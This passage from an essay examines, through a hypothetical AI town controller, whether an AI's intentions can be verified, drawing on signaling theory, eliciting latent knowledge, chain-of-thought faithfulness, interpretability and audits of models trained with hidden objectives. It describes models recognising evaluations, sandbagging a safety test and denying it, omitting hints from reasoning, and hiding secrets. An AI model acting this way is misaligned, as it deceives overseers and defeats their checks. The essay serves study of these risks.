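Outsiders could try to trigger the turn early by convincing the controller that nobody is watching. This works only if they can fool it, but Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that today's most advanced language models can often recognise when they are being evaluated.

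An AI that improves gradually may try to deceive people before it is good at it, so its builders might catch early attempts. If they watched closely for years and found none, that would be better evidence of good intentions than Mara's own experience. But she met the controller only after it could run a town, and everything she hears about its past comes from the controller itself.

### Why conduct does not settle what an agent wants

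Even if Mara had a complete and correct list of what the controller would do in every possible situation, rather than six years of observations, the list alone would not determine what the controller wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about an AI that tries to learn people's preferences by watching them, but its basic theorem applies whoever is watching.

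In this model, an agent has two parts. A *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. A *planner*, p, which includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases, turns the reward function into conduct, called the agent's *policy*, π, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows only π has to work out both p and R, but too many pairs fit. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

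When the controller mends Mara's roof, its actions on this and every other occasion fit three different explanations. It may want her to be dry and be good at getting what it wants, as she naturally assumes. It may want her to be soaked but be so incompetent that it always chooses the action that serves this aim worst. Or it may want nothing and mend roofs by reflex.

The second and third readings sound silly, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help Mara rule them out. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's main result. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Putting a minus sign in front of each part of the competent controller's description turns it into a description of an incompetent controller that wants the opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so both controllers behave the same way,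 and the second program is hardly any longer than the first.

Some absurd explanations may even be simpler than the true one. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the agent's conduct, and the reflex explanation contains almost nothing else. A realistic account of a human being needs much more information, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect when the person is buying wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is more complex, but they offer this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account.

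The result also assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long and every other explanation is extremely long, but they would first have to know the true explanation.

A more serious objection is that people work out one another's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must therefore share *normative assumptions* about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they didn't get these assumptions from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to work out what people want.

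The one good assumption Mara can make is that the controller is competent. This rules out a controller that wants to soak her but always fails. It doesn't distinguish a controller that wants her dry from one that wants her signature on something next year, since a competent controller with either aim would mend the roof. In principle, an observer can separate aims like these by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Mara has seen her controller in only one town, and she would need to see how it behaves with and without supervisors, and towards residents whose consent is useful and residents whose consent is worthless.

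The assumptions people make about each other's motives may also mislead her. If somebody brings soup to a sick neighbour, it is reasonable to suppose that they are being kind. People have long experience of why others do such things, but nobody has comparable experience of AIs that run towns.

I think the theorem matters less to Mara than its title suggests, though, because it grants her the complete list.

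With that list, she could look up what the controller does on the day nobody can stop it, and would hardly need to know why. But she has only six years of entries and cannot read the rest.

### Acts that a bad controller could not afford

Mara learns little from kindness that a bad controller could show without giving anything up. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an act is informative, using the example of employers who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them.

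In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education doesn't make anybody more productive, but each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only ½, in money and effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't study, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1. More productive workers do, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. The employers' belief that educated workers are more productive then turns out to be correct.

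This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If employers asked for less than 1, everybody would study, and if they asked for more than 2, nobody would. The result depends on Spence's assumption that the signal is easier to acquire for people who have the quality it signals. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

An act would be informative to Mara only if a bad controller would lose more by doing it than it would gain from her trust, while a good controller would lose less. Mending the roof fails this test because the controller only has to compute the result. Building her a palace or a mountain range would fail for the same reason, as would a tearful apology.

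An AI that owns the whole town probably can't make a significant sacrifice inside it. Outside the town, computing power and electricity may be scarce. If a controller indifferent to Mara could use her share of the hardware for something it cares about, it gives up some of that every year it keeps her running. But Mara can't see the hardware, so if the controller announces that it has given up a tenth of its computers to let her keep her memories, she can't check whether it has.

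Mara could also deny the controller something it wants from her. If she suspects that it needs her consent to some change, she can refuse and see whether it accepts her answer. It loses little by accepting if it cares about her wishes, but may lose a lot if it was after her consent. However, a patient controller can accept the refusal and ask again in ten years, or ask a copy of her. The test also requires her to guess correctly what the controller wants. Power might be the one thing that any bad controller would hate to lose, but Mara would need someone outside her environment to confirm that it had given any up.

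How much the controller must sacrifice for the act to count as evidence depends on what it would gain from Mara's trust. A controller that needs her cooperation for an enormous project would sacrifice a lot to get it. One that already runs her mind and needs nothing from her would gain almost nothing from being trusted, so even a modest real sacrifice would not be worth making to win that trust. Mara could then take the sacrifice seriously, if she could verify it and knew that the controller had no use for her trust.

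Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can alter, from *indices*, such as age, which a person can't. Mara has almost no indices, since the controller can alter nearly everything she observes about it. The employers in Spence's model also learn how productive their workers are after hiring them, so they can correct a mistaken belief about education. Mara may discover a mistake about the controller only when it no longer needs to pretend.

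### Evidence that the controller selects

The controller can also mislead Mara by choosing which facts she gets to examine, even if every fact is true and she reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this can happen, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly, and both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, but the law requires him to report the full result.

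Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because any given defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions by deliberately choosing a less accurate investigation, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, the investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant with this result is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when the chances are equal. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

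Her reasoning is correct. For the other 40 defendants, the result proves innocence, and her average estimate of guilt across all 100 cases is still 30 per cent, as Bayes's rule requires. But the investigation hasn't helped her, because she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

Suppose the controller wants Mara to accept a change to her mind. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the change is safe, and she will accept it if she comes to believe it is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous. If the controller chooses the safety test, it can get her to accept 60 per cent of the time, and the change will be dangerous in half of those cases.

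Mara can protect herself by requiring more certainty before she accepts a change. Because her average estimate has to stay at 30 per cent, the chance that a test raises it to a higher level *t* is at most 0.3 ÷ *t*. If she insists on being 90 per cent sure, the controller can persuade her at most a third of the time, and the chance that she accepts a dangerous change falls from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent.

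This protection relies on conditions that may not hold for Mara. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor can't change or hide the result. The prosecutor also starts out knowing no more than the judge about whether the defendant is guilty. But the controller knows whether it means well before it offers any test. A bad controller could propose the same test as a good one and then supply the result that a good one would get.

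*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when the sender can sometimes replace the result. In one example, a central bank reports on the economy to a firm deciding how much to invest. The bank issues its official report with some probability, and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. The firm can't tell which one it received.

The prosecutor in the example can still get his 60 convictions if he can rewrite the findings in no more than three cases out of seven, because he can compensate by ordering a more accurate investigation. If he can rewrite them more often, he gets none. Even with a perfect forensic test, more than 30 innocent defendants would then have findings of guilt, along with only 30 guilty ones, so a rational judge would acquit them all.

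An AI with good intentions also has trouble proving them. If Mara knows that the AI can rewrite every test result, she has no reason to believe a favourable one, even when it is true.

### When hiding something gives it away

There is a more hopeful argument that people expose themselves by hiding things. Milgrom considers a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check his claims or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom shows that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

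For example, suppose that restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, that each score is equally common, and that customers treat any restaurant that hides its score as average, a 3. Restaurants with a 4 or a 5 lose by hiding their scores, so they put them in the window. Customers notice that only the 1s, 2s and 3s still hide their scores, so they lower their estimate to 2. The 3s then reveal their scores too, and after them the 2s. Only the 1s are left, and customers know that a hidden score is a 1.

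Real businesses often stay silent anyway. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists several explanations from other economists. Disclosure may be expensive, customers may not understand the information, and sellers may avoid collecting data they would later have to reveal. A seller with good news today may also keep quiet because disclosing it would make silence harder to explain when the news is bad.

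Jin and her colleagues removed these complications in a laboratory game. One player learned a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was closer to the truth. Participants played 45 rounds, switching roles and partners at random. Even so, guessers tended to guess too high when their partners said nothing, and players with low numbers took advantage of this by staying silent.

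The guessers improved when the experimenters told them the true number after every round. They also improved when they learned how often players with each number had chosen to reveal it. Telling them only the average of the revealed numbers made no difference. Mara is in a worse position than any of these guessers, because she has no experience of other controllers and nobody tells her afterwards whether her guess was right.

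Milgrom's result would not hold for Mara even if she were perfectly sceptical. His salesman cannot make false reports, whereas the controller can write any record it likes. The salesman also loses sales if the buyer becomes suspicious, but the controller may lose nothing if Mara does, because she can't move to another town.

Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman shows the most favourable ones. Suppose the controller's records are accurate, but Mara has time to read only 50 pages of them. If 5 per cent of the pages contain something damning, 50 pages drawn at random would include at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time, while 50 pages chosen by a bad controller would include none.

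Milgrom's buyer can also check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Mara cannot do.

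## Whether the AI will answer questions truthfully

Milgrom's salesman could hide facts from the buyer but couldn't lie to her. The controller can give any answer to Mara's questions, true or false, and no answer carries a greater direct penalty than another. Economists call this *cheap talk*. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it as a game in which the players' preferences don't depend directly on the messages. The speaker and the listener care about the facts and about what the listener does, so a message affects them only if it changes what the listener does.

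### When free statements carry information

A speaker's statements can be informative even when the listener can't check them and the speaker faces no penalty for lying. If a driver asks her passenger which exit to take, and they are going to the same wedding, he has no reason to name the wrong one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the speaker's and listener's interests agree only in part. The speaker then reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and he can be more precise when their interests are closer.

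Suppose the town library needs reorganising and the controller knows how long this will take. Any time from 0 to 10 hours is equally likely. Mara wants to work exactly the hours needed, but the controller wants her to work one hour more. If she believed its exact figures, it would add an hour to each. She would learn to subtract the hour, and it would then add more.

*Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a formula for cases of this kind. By that formula, the controller can credibly tell Mara at most whether the job will take less or more than three hours. She would work 1.5 hours if it said "less" and 6.5 if it said "more", which are the midpoints of the two ranges. If the job takes exactly three hours, the controller wants her to work four, which is 2.5 hours from both 1.5 and 6.5. It prefers her to work 1.5 hours for any shorter job and 6.5 for any longer one, so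 it has no reason to lie. If it wanted only half an hour extra, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted 2.5 hours extra or more, it could tell her nothing credible.

"Do you mean me well?" is a much worse question than "How long will this take?", because a bad controller that needs Mara's cooperation would also say yes. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which cheap talk conveys no information, because the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. Economists call the outcome a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the speaker's words don't depend on the facts and the listener ignores them. Babbling is possible even between friends, since a speaker who is ignored has no reason to choose his words carefully.

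Mara would learn something if the controller answered "no", but only a controller that didn't want her trust would give that answer. A bad controller that needed nothing from her might answer "yes" or "no".

A speaker with a fixed aim can still be believable about other matters. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and doesn't care which one the customer buys, so she can believe him when he tells her which is better for her. In the example, this advice raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds and also leaves the customer better off. Similarly, the controller might truthfully tell Mara which of two changes to her mind would suit her better because it wants her to accept one of them, but that wouldn't show that she should accept either.

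Mara has also had six years to talk to the controller. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side has all the information. But this doesn't help with her main question, because a bad controller that wants the trust a good one would earn can give the good one's answer at every turn.

People are not usually so free to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and Milgrom's setting as the ends of a range. In between, speakers can lie, but lying has a downside for them, such as guilt. The controller's makers may have tried to put it in the middle by training it to be honest.

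### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how such training could fail even if the AI had no wish to deceive anyone. The problem is to train an AI to report its *latent knowledge*, which is what the AI knows but the person questioning it cannot observe.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery that is too complicated for the owner to operate. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The owner can't follow most of these sequences, but she can say whether the predicted video looks good. The AI learns to imitate her judgments and searches for the sequence whose predicted video looks best.

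The search may find a plan that fools the camera. If a thief puts a screen in front of the lens with a picture of the diamond on it, the video looks perfect while he walks out with the stone. The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system could fool those as well and the owner would be in an arms race with her own vault. (A sensor that the AI doesn't know about raises different questions.)

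However, the predictor must have worked out that the screen would be there, or it couldn't have predicted the picture on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a *reporter*, a part of the AI that uses the predictor's calculations to answer the owner's questions, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Its makers train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can see from the video what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases, where people can't tell.

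Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's calculations corresponds to the diamond and says where it is. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. In the easy cases the person is always right, so both reporters give the same answers. They differ only when the thief has a perfect screen, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

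If the people who label the training examples make mistakes, the human simulator even has an advantage, because it reproduces their mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

A controller that learned to be a human simulator might tell Mara that her sister wrote a letter, because the people who graded its training answers would have believed she did. It would have passed every test those people could grade. This differs from cheap talk because the controller needn't have any plan for Mara that the lie would serve.

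### Attempts to train the right reporter

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a possible AI for which it would fail. A single plausible failure is enough to reject the method, because the researchers want a method that works however the AI thinks.

One proposal is to train the reporter on examples labeled by a person who knows more than the viewers. She operates the vault herself, tries to fool other people, and then labels the example with what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weak points that a human could discover. She exploits number 9, while a viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong with them and concludes that the diamond is safe. Training would penalize a reporter that imitated this viewer. But a reporter could imitate an ideal viewer who checks all hundred weak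 points. It would do perfectly in training and would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

The makers could give the operator AI assistants to teach her more physics. This would narrow the gap between her knowledge and that of the vault's AI, but the AI might have learned what it knows using far fewer resources than it would take to explain the same things to a person. She might then still be unable to understand some of what it knew.

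Another idea is to favour reporters that can answer early in the predictor's calculation. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has calculated that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait, because the screen might rip an hour later and let the viewer see that the diamond has gone. Penalising reporters during training for using the later stages of the calculation would therefore seem to favour the direct translator.

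The counterexample involves a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera so well that nobody could ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal anything. At that point the predictor can't yet determine whether the diamond will disappear, but it can already predict that the viewer will never think it has. A bad reporter can say that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will believe it is, so it sometimes answers earlier than an honest reporter could.

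The trainers could also check answers for consistency. Suppose they have two nearly identical videos, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A human simulator reports only the obvious tampering, so comparing its two answers would raise suspicion. If the trainers choose the comparisons at random, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of questions it can't foresee, and telling the truth might take less computation.

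Christiano and colleagues suggest, however, that a reporter could learn to look consistent on whatever checks humans can apply. The effort this takes would depend mostly on how people think, so for a complicated enough predictor it could be less than the effort of translating honestly. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive. It is the weakest of their counterexamples, and consistency checks could still work.

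All these failures involve imagined AIs that Christiano and colleagues describe as reasoning with a tidy network of probabilities. They show that an AI could learn the wrong reporter, but not how often this would happen. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. He announced prizes for proposals in January 2022. Three years later, the page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, still called the problem open.

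Even a complete solution would not directly answer Mara's question, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose plain facts about the world, such as where a diamond is, and avoided questions about what the AI is trying to do. But Mara could ask factual questions too, such as "Did my sister write this letter?" She could also ask about the future, and a good predictor could tell her, for example, whether she will still be able to refuse the next change if she agrees to this one. An AI that never lied could still harm her, but if she could rely on the answers to a few hundred such questions, she would have less need to ask about its intentions.

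### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues formulated the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and proved a limit on what training can guarantee. Their main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine.

In a diagram of the situation, arrows run from causes to effects. Sunshine affects the three measurements. The measurements and the question affect the AI's answer, which affects its reward. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't see whether the sun shone and so can't make the reward depend on it directly.

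A variable is *observable* for someone making a decision if they can see its value at the time, and otherwise it is *latent*. The same variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Neptune's position was latent for all astronomers, who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns variables that are latent for whoever asks the questions. Mara, for example, can see the words of a letter but not who wrote it, so its author is latent for her.

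Friedl and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. Writing Y for the variable in the question and d for the AI's answer, an honest answer satisfies

Pr(Y = d | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes), for every possible value y

where the probabilities are the AI's own. A football referee who relies on linesmen, and repeats one of their rare wrong calls, is honest without being truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that somebody has bribed the linesmen.

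Friedl and colleagues prove that if an AI is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This makes it reasonable to train honesty by rewarding correct answers, as long as somebody can tell which answers are correct.

The *evaluator* is the person or automatic check that rewards the AI's answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An *evaluation simulator* is an AI that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe. Christiano's human simulator is one kind.

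If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the highest possible score is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the developers grade 1,000 answers about whether it was sunny, and wrongly mark ten cold, sunny days as overcast because they assume that cold days are overcast. An AI that answers every question truthfully scores 990, while one that has learned to predict the developers' mistakes and gives the answers they expect scores 1,000. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because no AI can predict them.

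The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all during training. It assumes two things:

- The evaluator would make mistakes in at least one situation outside the training.
- The training method is indifferent between all AIs that perform as well as possible in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

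The proof compares two goals that an AI might acquire:

U = 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y given what the AI observes, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's, and 0 otherwise

During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers maximise U and Ũ, and an AI that pursues Ũ performs perfectly. Suppose the wind gauge later jams at zero, and the AI learns of this but the evaluator doesn't. Asked about the wind on a stormy day, an AI with goal U says that it is windy, but one with goal Ũ says that it is calm, because the evaluator will think so. Training favoured neither goal, so the developers can't be certain which one the AI has.

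This proof is short and relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. If two AIs behave identically whenever anyone is grading them, and the method has no other way to choose between them, it might choose either. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about conduct arose in a similar way, because very different aims produced the same behaviour. Friedl and colleagues mainly clarify which assumptions a successful method would have to break.

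The theorem shows only that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, which is much less than the title suggests. A method that produced an honest AI 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem, which shows that failure is possible but not how likely it is. Developers could reward an AI for what goes on inside it as well as for its answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. A training method might also favour honest AIs for some other reason, such as the amount of computation they need, which is what Christiano and colleagues were trying to achieve. Nor does the theorem rule out guaranteeing honesty with an evaluator who would never be wrong in any situation, though nobody has one.

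In other respects, the theorem understates how hard the problem is. It assumes that the AI and the people questioning it divide the world into the same variables, so the AI always has a belief about what they ask. But a controller might think about Mara in terms that include nothing like "well-being". Friedl and colleagues wonder what an honest answer would be in such a case.

Economists have ways to reward honesty. Scoring rules reward a weather forecaster most when she reports the probabilities she believes, and in some auctions the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. These methods require the forecaster's employer to find out later whether it rained, and the auctioneer to hand over the item. Mara may never find out what happened, and she has little to offer as a reward, so she needs a controller that would answer honestly without one.

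Mara's position is worse if the controller is still learning from her, for example because its owners count her satisfaction with its answers as feedback. She is then the evaluator, and a controller that runs her mind can predict her mistakes better than anyone could predict a developer's. The result about predictable mistakes assumes that answers affect only the reward, which isn't true of answers that Mara acts on, but the controller would still score best by telling her what she would believe anyway.

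### Experiments with models that keep secrets

Researchers can't yet study an AI like Mara's controller, but they can train a language model to hide a fact and then try to uncover it. Because they chose the fact, they know when they have succeeded. This is practice for detecting real deception. A 2025 study found that OpenAI's model o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety test and then denied it when asked.

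In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used 12 sets of questions and trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Even when a model gave the wrong answer, they could usually recover the right one from its internal states, so the training had changed the models' answers without removing the correct information.

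*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of extracting a secret from a language model, including several that need no access to the model's internals. The researchers trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. A separate, smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret from what each technique produced.

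| Secret | Model that kept it | Training examples about the secret | What the auditor had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 300 conversations | Name the word in one guess |
| A coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 43,000 | State the instruction within five guesses |
| Whether the user is a man or a woman | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 500 | Choose between the two |

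The model that knew the user's sex is the closest to a controller with something to hide. It was trained on ordinary questions about matters such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a user of one sex, for example a woman. Nobody told it that the user was a woman, so it had to infer this. When a user asked it about her gender "just between us", it replied that it had no information. The researchers then gave it questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's sex. It did about as well as a model without this training that was told the user's sex, so it did know.

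The technique that worked best in all three settings was to write the beginning of the model's reply for it. The researchers asked for the secret, started the answer with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. A language model continues text, and the most likely continuation of those words is the secret. Having the model write the user's next line, in which the user guesses the secret, also worked very well, possibly because the models had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. Techniques that examined the models' internal states helped the auditor consistently, but less.

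These results are encouraging about one fairly shallow kind of concealment. The models were small and had nothing to gain from keeping their secrets, which two of them had learned from a few hundred examples. The auditor also knew in advance what sort of secret to look for, whereas Mara doesn't know whether there is one. A good guesser could sometimes work out the hidden word from the model's hints alone.

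Mara also couldn't use most of the successful techniques, such as starting the controller's sentences for it or making it write her side of the conversation. She could ask trick questions, but Cywiński and colleagues expected little from those because they had trained their models to resist them. She could also tell the controller many stories about assistants that gave up their secrets, as the researchers also tried, and hope that it would follow the pattern. A controller more capable than any human would presumably notice what she was doing.

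People outside the town who had access to the controller's computer could write the start of its replies and read how it continued them. They would then need to tell Mara what they found, but at present any message from them would reach her through the controller.

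## What can be learned by looking inside the AI

If Mara can't rely on the controller's answers, she could ask to see how it works. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that controllers with opposite aims can behave identically. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, argues that the algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should still differ, which is a reason to look inside AI systems. The theorem on honest answers doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training that rewards behaviour.

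### Four things called transparency

The controller's owners might publish the rules it is supposed to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has such a document and calls it a constitution. If the rules for Mara's town forbid the controller from editing a resident's memory without consent, she knows what would count as a breach, and she would learn a great deal from a proven one. But the rules describe what the makers wanted, which may differ from what their training produced, and the owners of a bad controller could publish the same rules.

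The controller might instead show Mara its stated reasoning. Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If she could read what the controller wrote before it mended her roof, she might find that it was considering her comfort, or how to get her to sign something next year. However, the text may leave out the real reason it mended the roof.

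While a model works, it computes huge quantities of numbers that never become text. *Interpretability* is the field that tries to make sense of them. If Mara could interpret these numbers reliably, she could learn what the controller was considering at a given moment, whether or not it wrote that down.

Open code means publishing the program itself, which for a language model includes some fairly short code and the *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A few developers also release the training data, as the research institute AI2 does for its OLMo models. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, so they come without explanations. Reading all 32 billion weights of a larger OLMo model at one per second would take about a thousand years and still not reveal what the model was trying to do. Open code is useful mainly because it lets people run the model, test it and apply interpretability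 methods to it.

### How often stated reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers can test whether a model accurately reports its reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and an accurate account of its reasoning should include the hint.

Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than the reasoning that included it, so longer reasoning is not a sign of candour. In a related experiment, models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to use them but mentioned them less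 than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, and the rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These rates depend partly on what counts as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but a keyword count can't establish that, since an answer may omit the hint because it is short.

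Planting hints is artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models that have learned to reason at length mention influences such as planted hints significantly more often than other models do.

An AI's written reasoning can expose bad conduct even when it is incomplete. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes experiments in which models cheated on programming tasks during training. They often wrote openly about how to cheat, and a monitor that read their reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only their actions. Mara would therefore have good reason to read the controller's notes if she could get them. A note that revealed bad intentions would be strong evidence against the controller,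 but a harmless note would be weak evidence in its favour, especially if the controller expected her to read it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the reasoning of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Reading a model's internal states

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, a method of reading concepts that a model has not put into words.

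A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and it updates the list in a series of steps called layers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. The final list is therefore easy to interpret, but the lists in the middle are not. The lens translates a middle list into words as follows:

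1. The researchers choose a middle layer and calculate how a tiny change to each number there would change the final lists, both for the current token and for later ones. The resulting table of rates is a *Jacobian*.
2. They repeat this at many points in a thousand different texts and average the tables. The average keeps the effects that a number usually has and removes those peculiar to one text.
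3. To read a new state, they multiply its numbers by the averaged table and apply the model's own final conversion. This gives a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later.

In symbols, if h is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and token t, the averaged table and the readout are

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and over all t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

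Here W is the model's table for turning the final list into word scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Suppose raising one number by 1 raises the score for "boat" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The average effect is 2, so if that number is 4 in a new state, it adds 8 to the score for "boat".

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

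That replacement matters because a model can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the hidden concept produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in two Claude models and 54 per cent of the time in a smaller one. People outside Anthropic can try the method on models with published weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one such model.

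The lens misses a great deal. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When they asked it for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have also stored the language somewhere else, in a form that the swap didn't change.

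### Audits of models with hidden aims

Researchers who look inside an ordinary model to find its aims have no known answer to check their findings against. Marks and colleagues solved this problem in 2025 by building a Claude model with a secret objective. They taught it that the automatic graders used in training had certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits the same work with introducing the term *alignment audit* for a systematic search for hidden aims in a model that seems well behaved.

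Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams given the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed despite extensive efforts.

Mara is in the position of the fourth team. The result suggests that access matters a lot, though four teams and one model are a small sample. It doesn't show that reading internal states was the decisive advantage, since the successful teams also had the training data, which may contain a model's objective in plain English.

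Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens to this model. They found "reward" and "bias" among the leading words at the start of its replies, even when the user asked "What is 17 times 23?" or requested a banana bread recipe. Neither word was among the leading words in a comparison model without the secret objective. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to count, and most of the other leading words were ones like "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who didn't know the secret might have missed "reward" and "bias".

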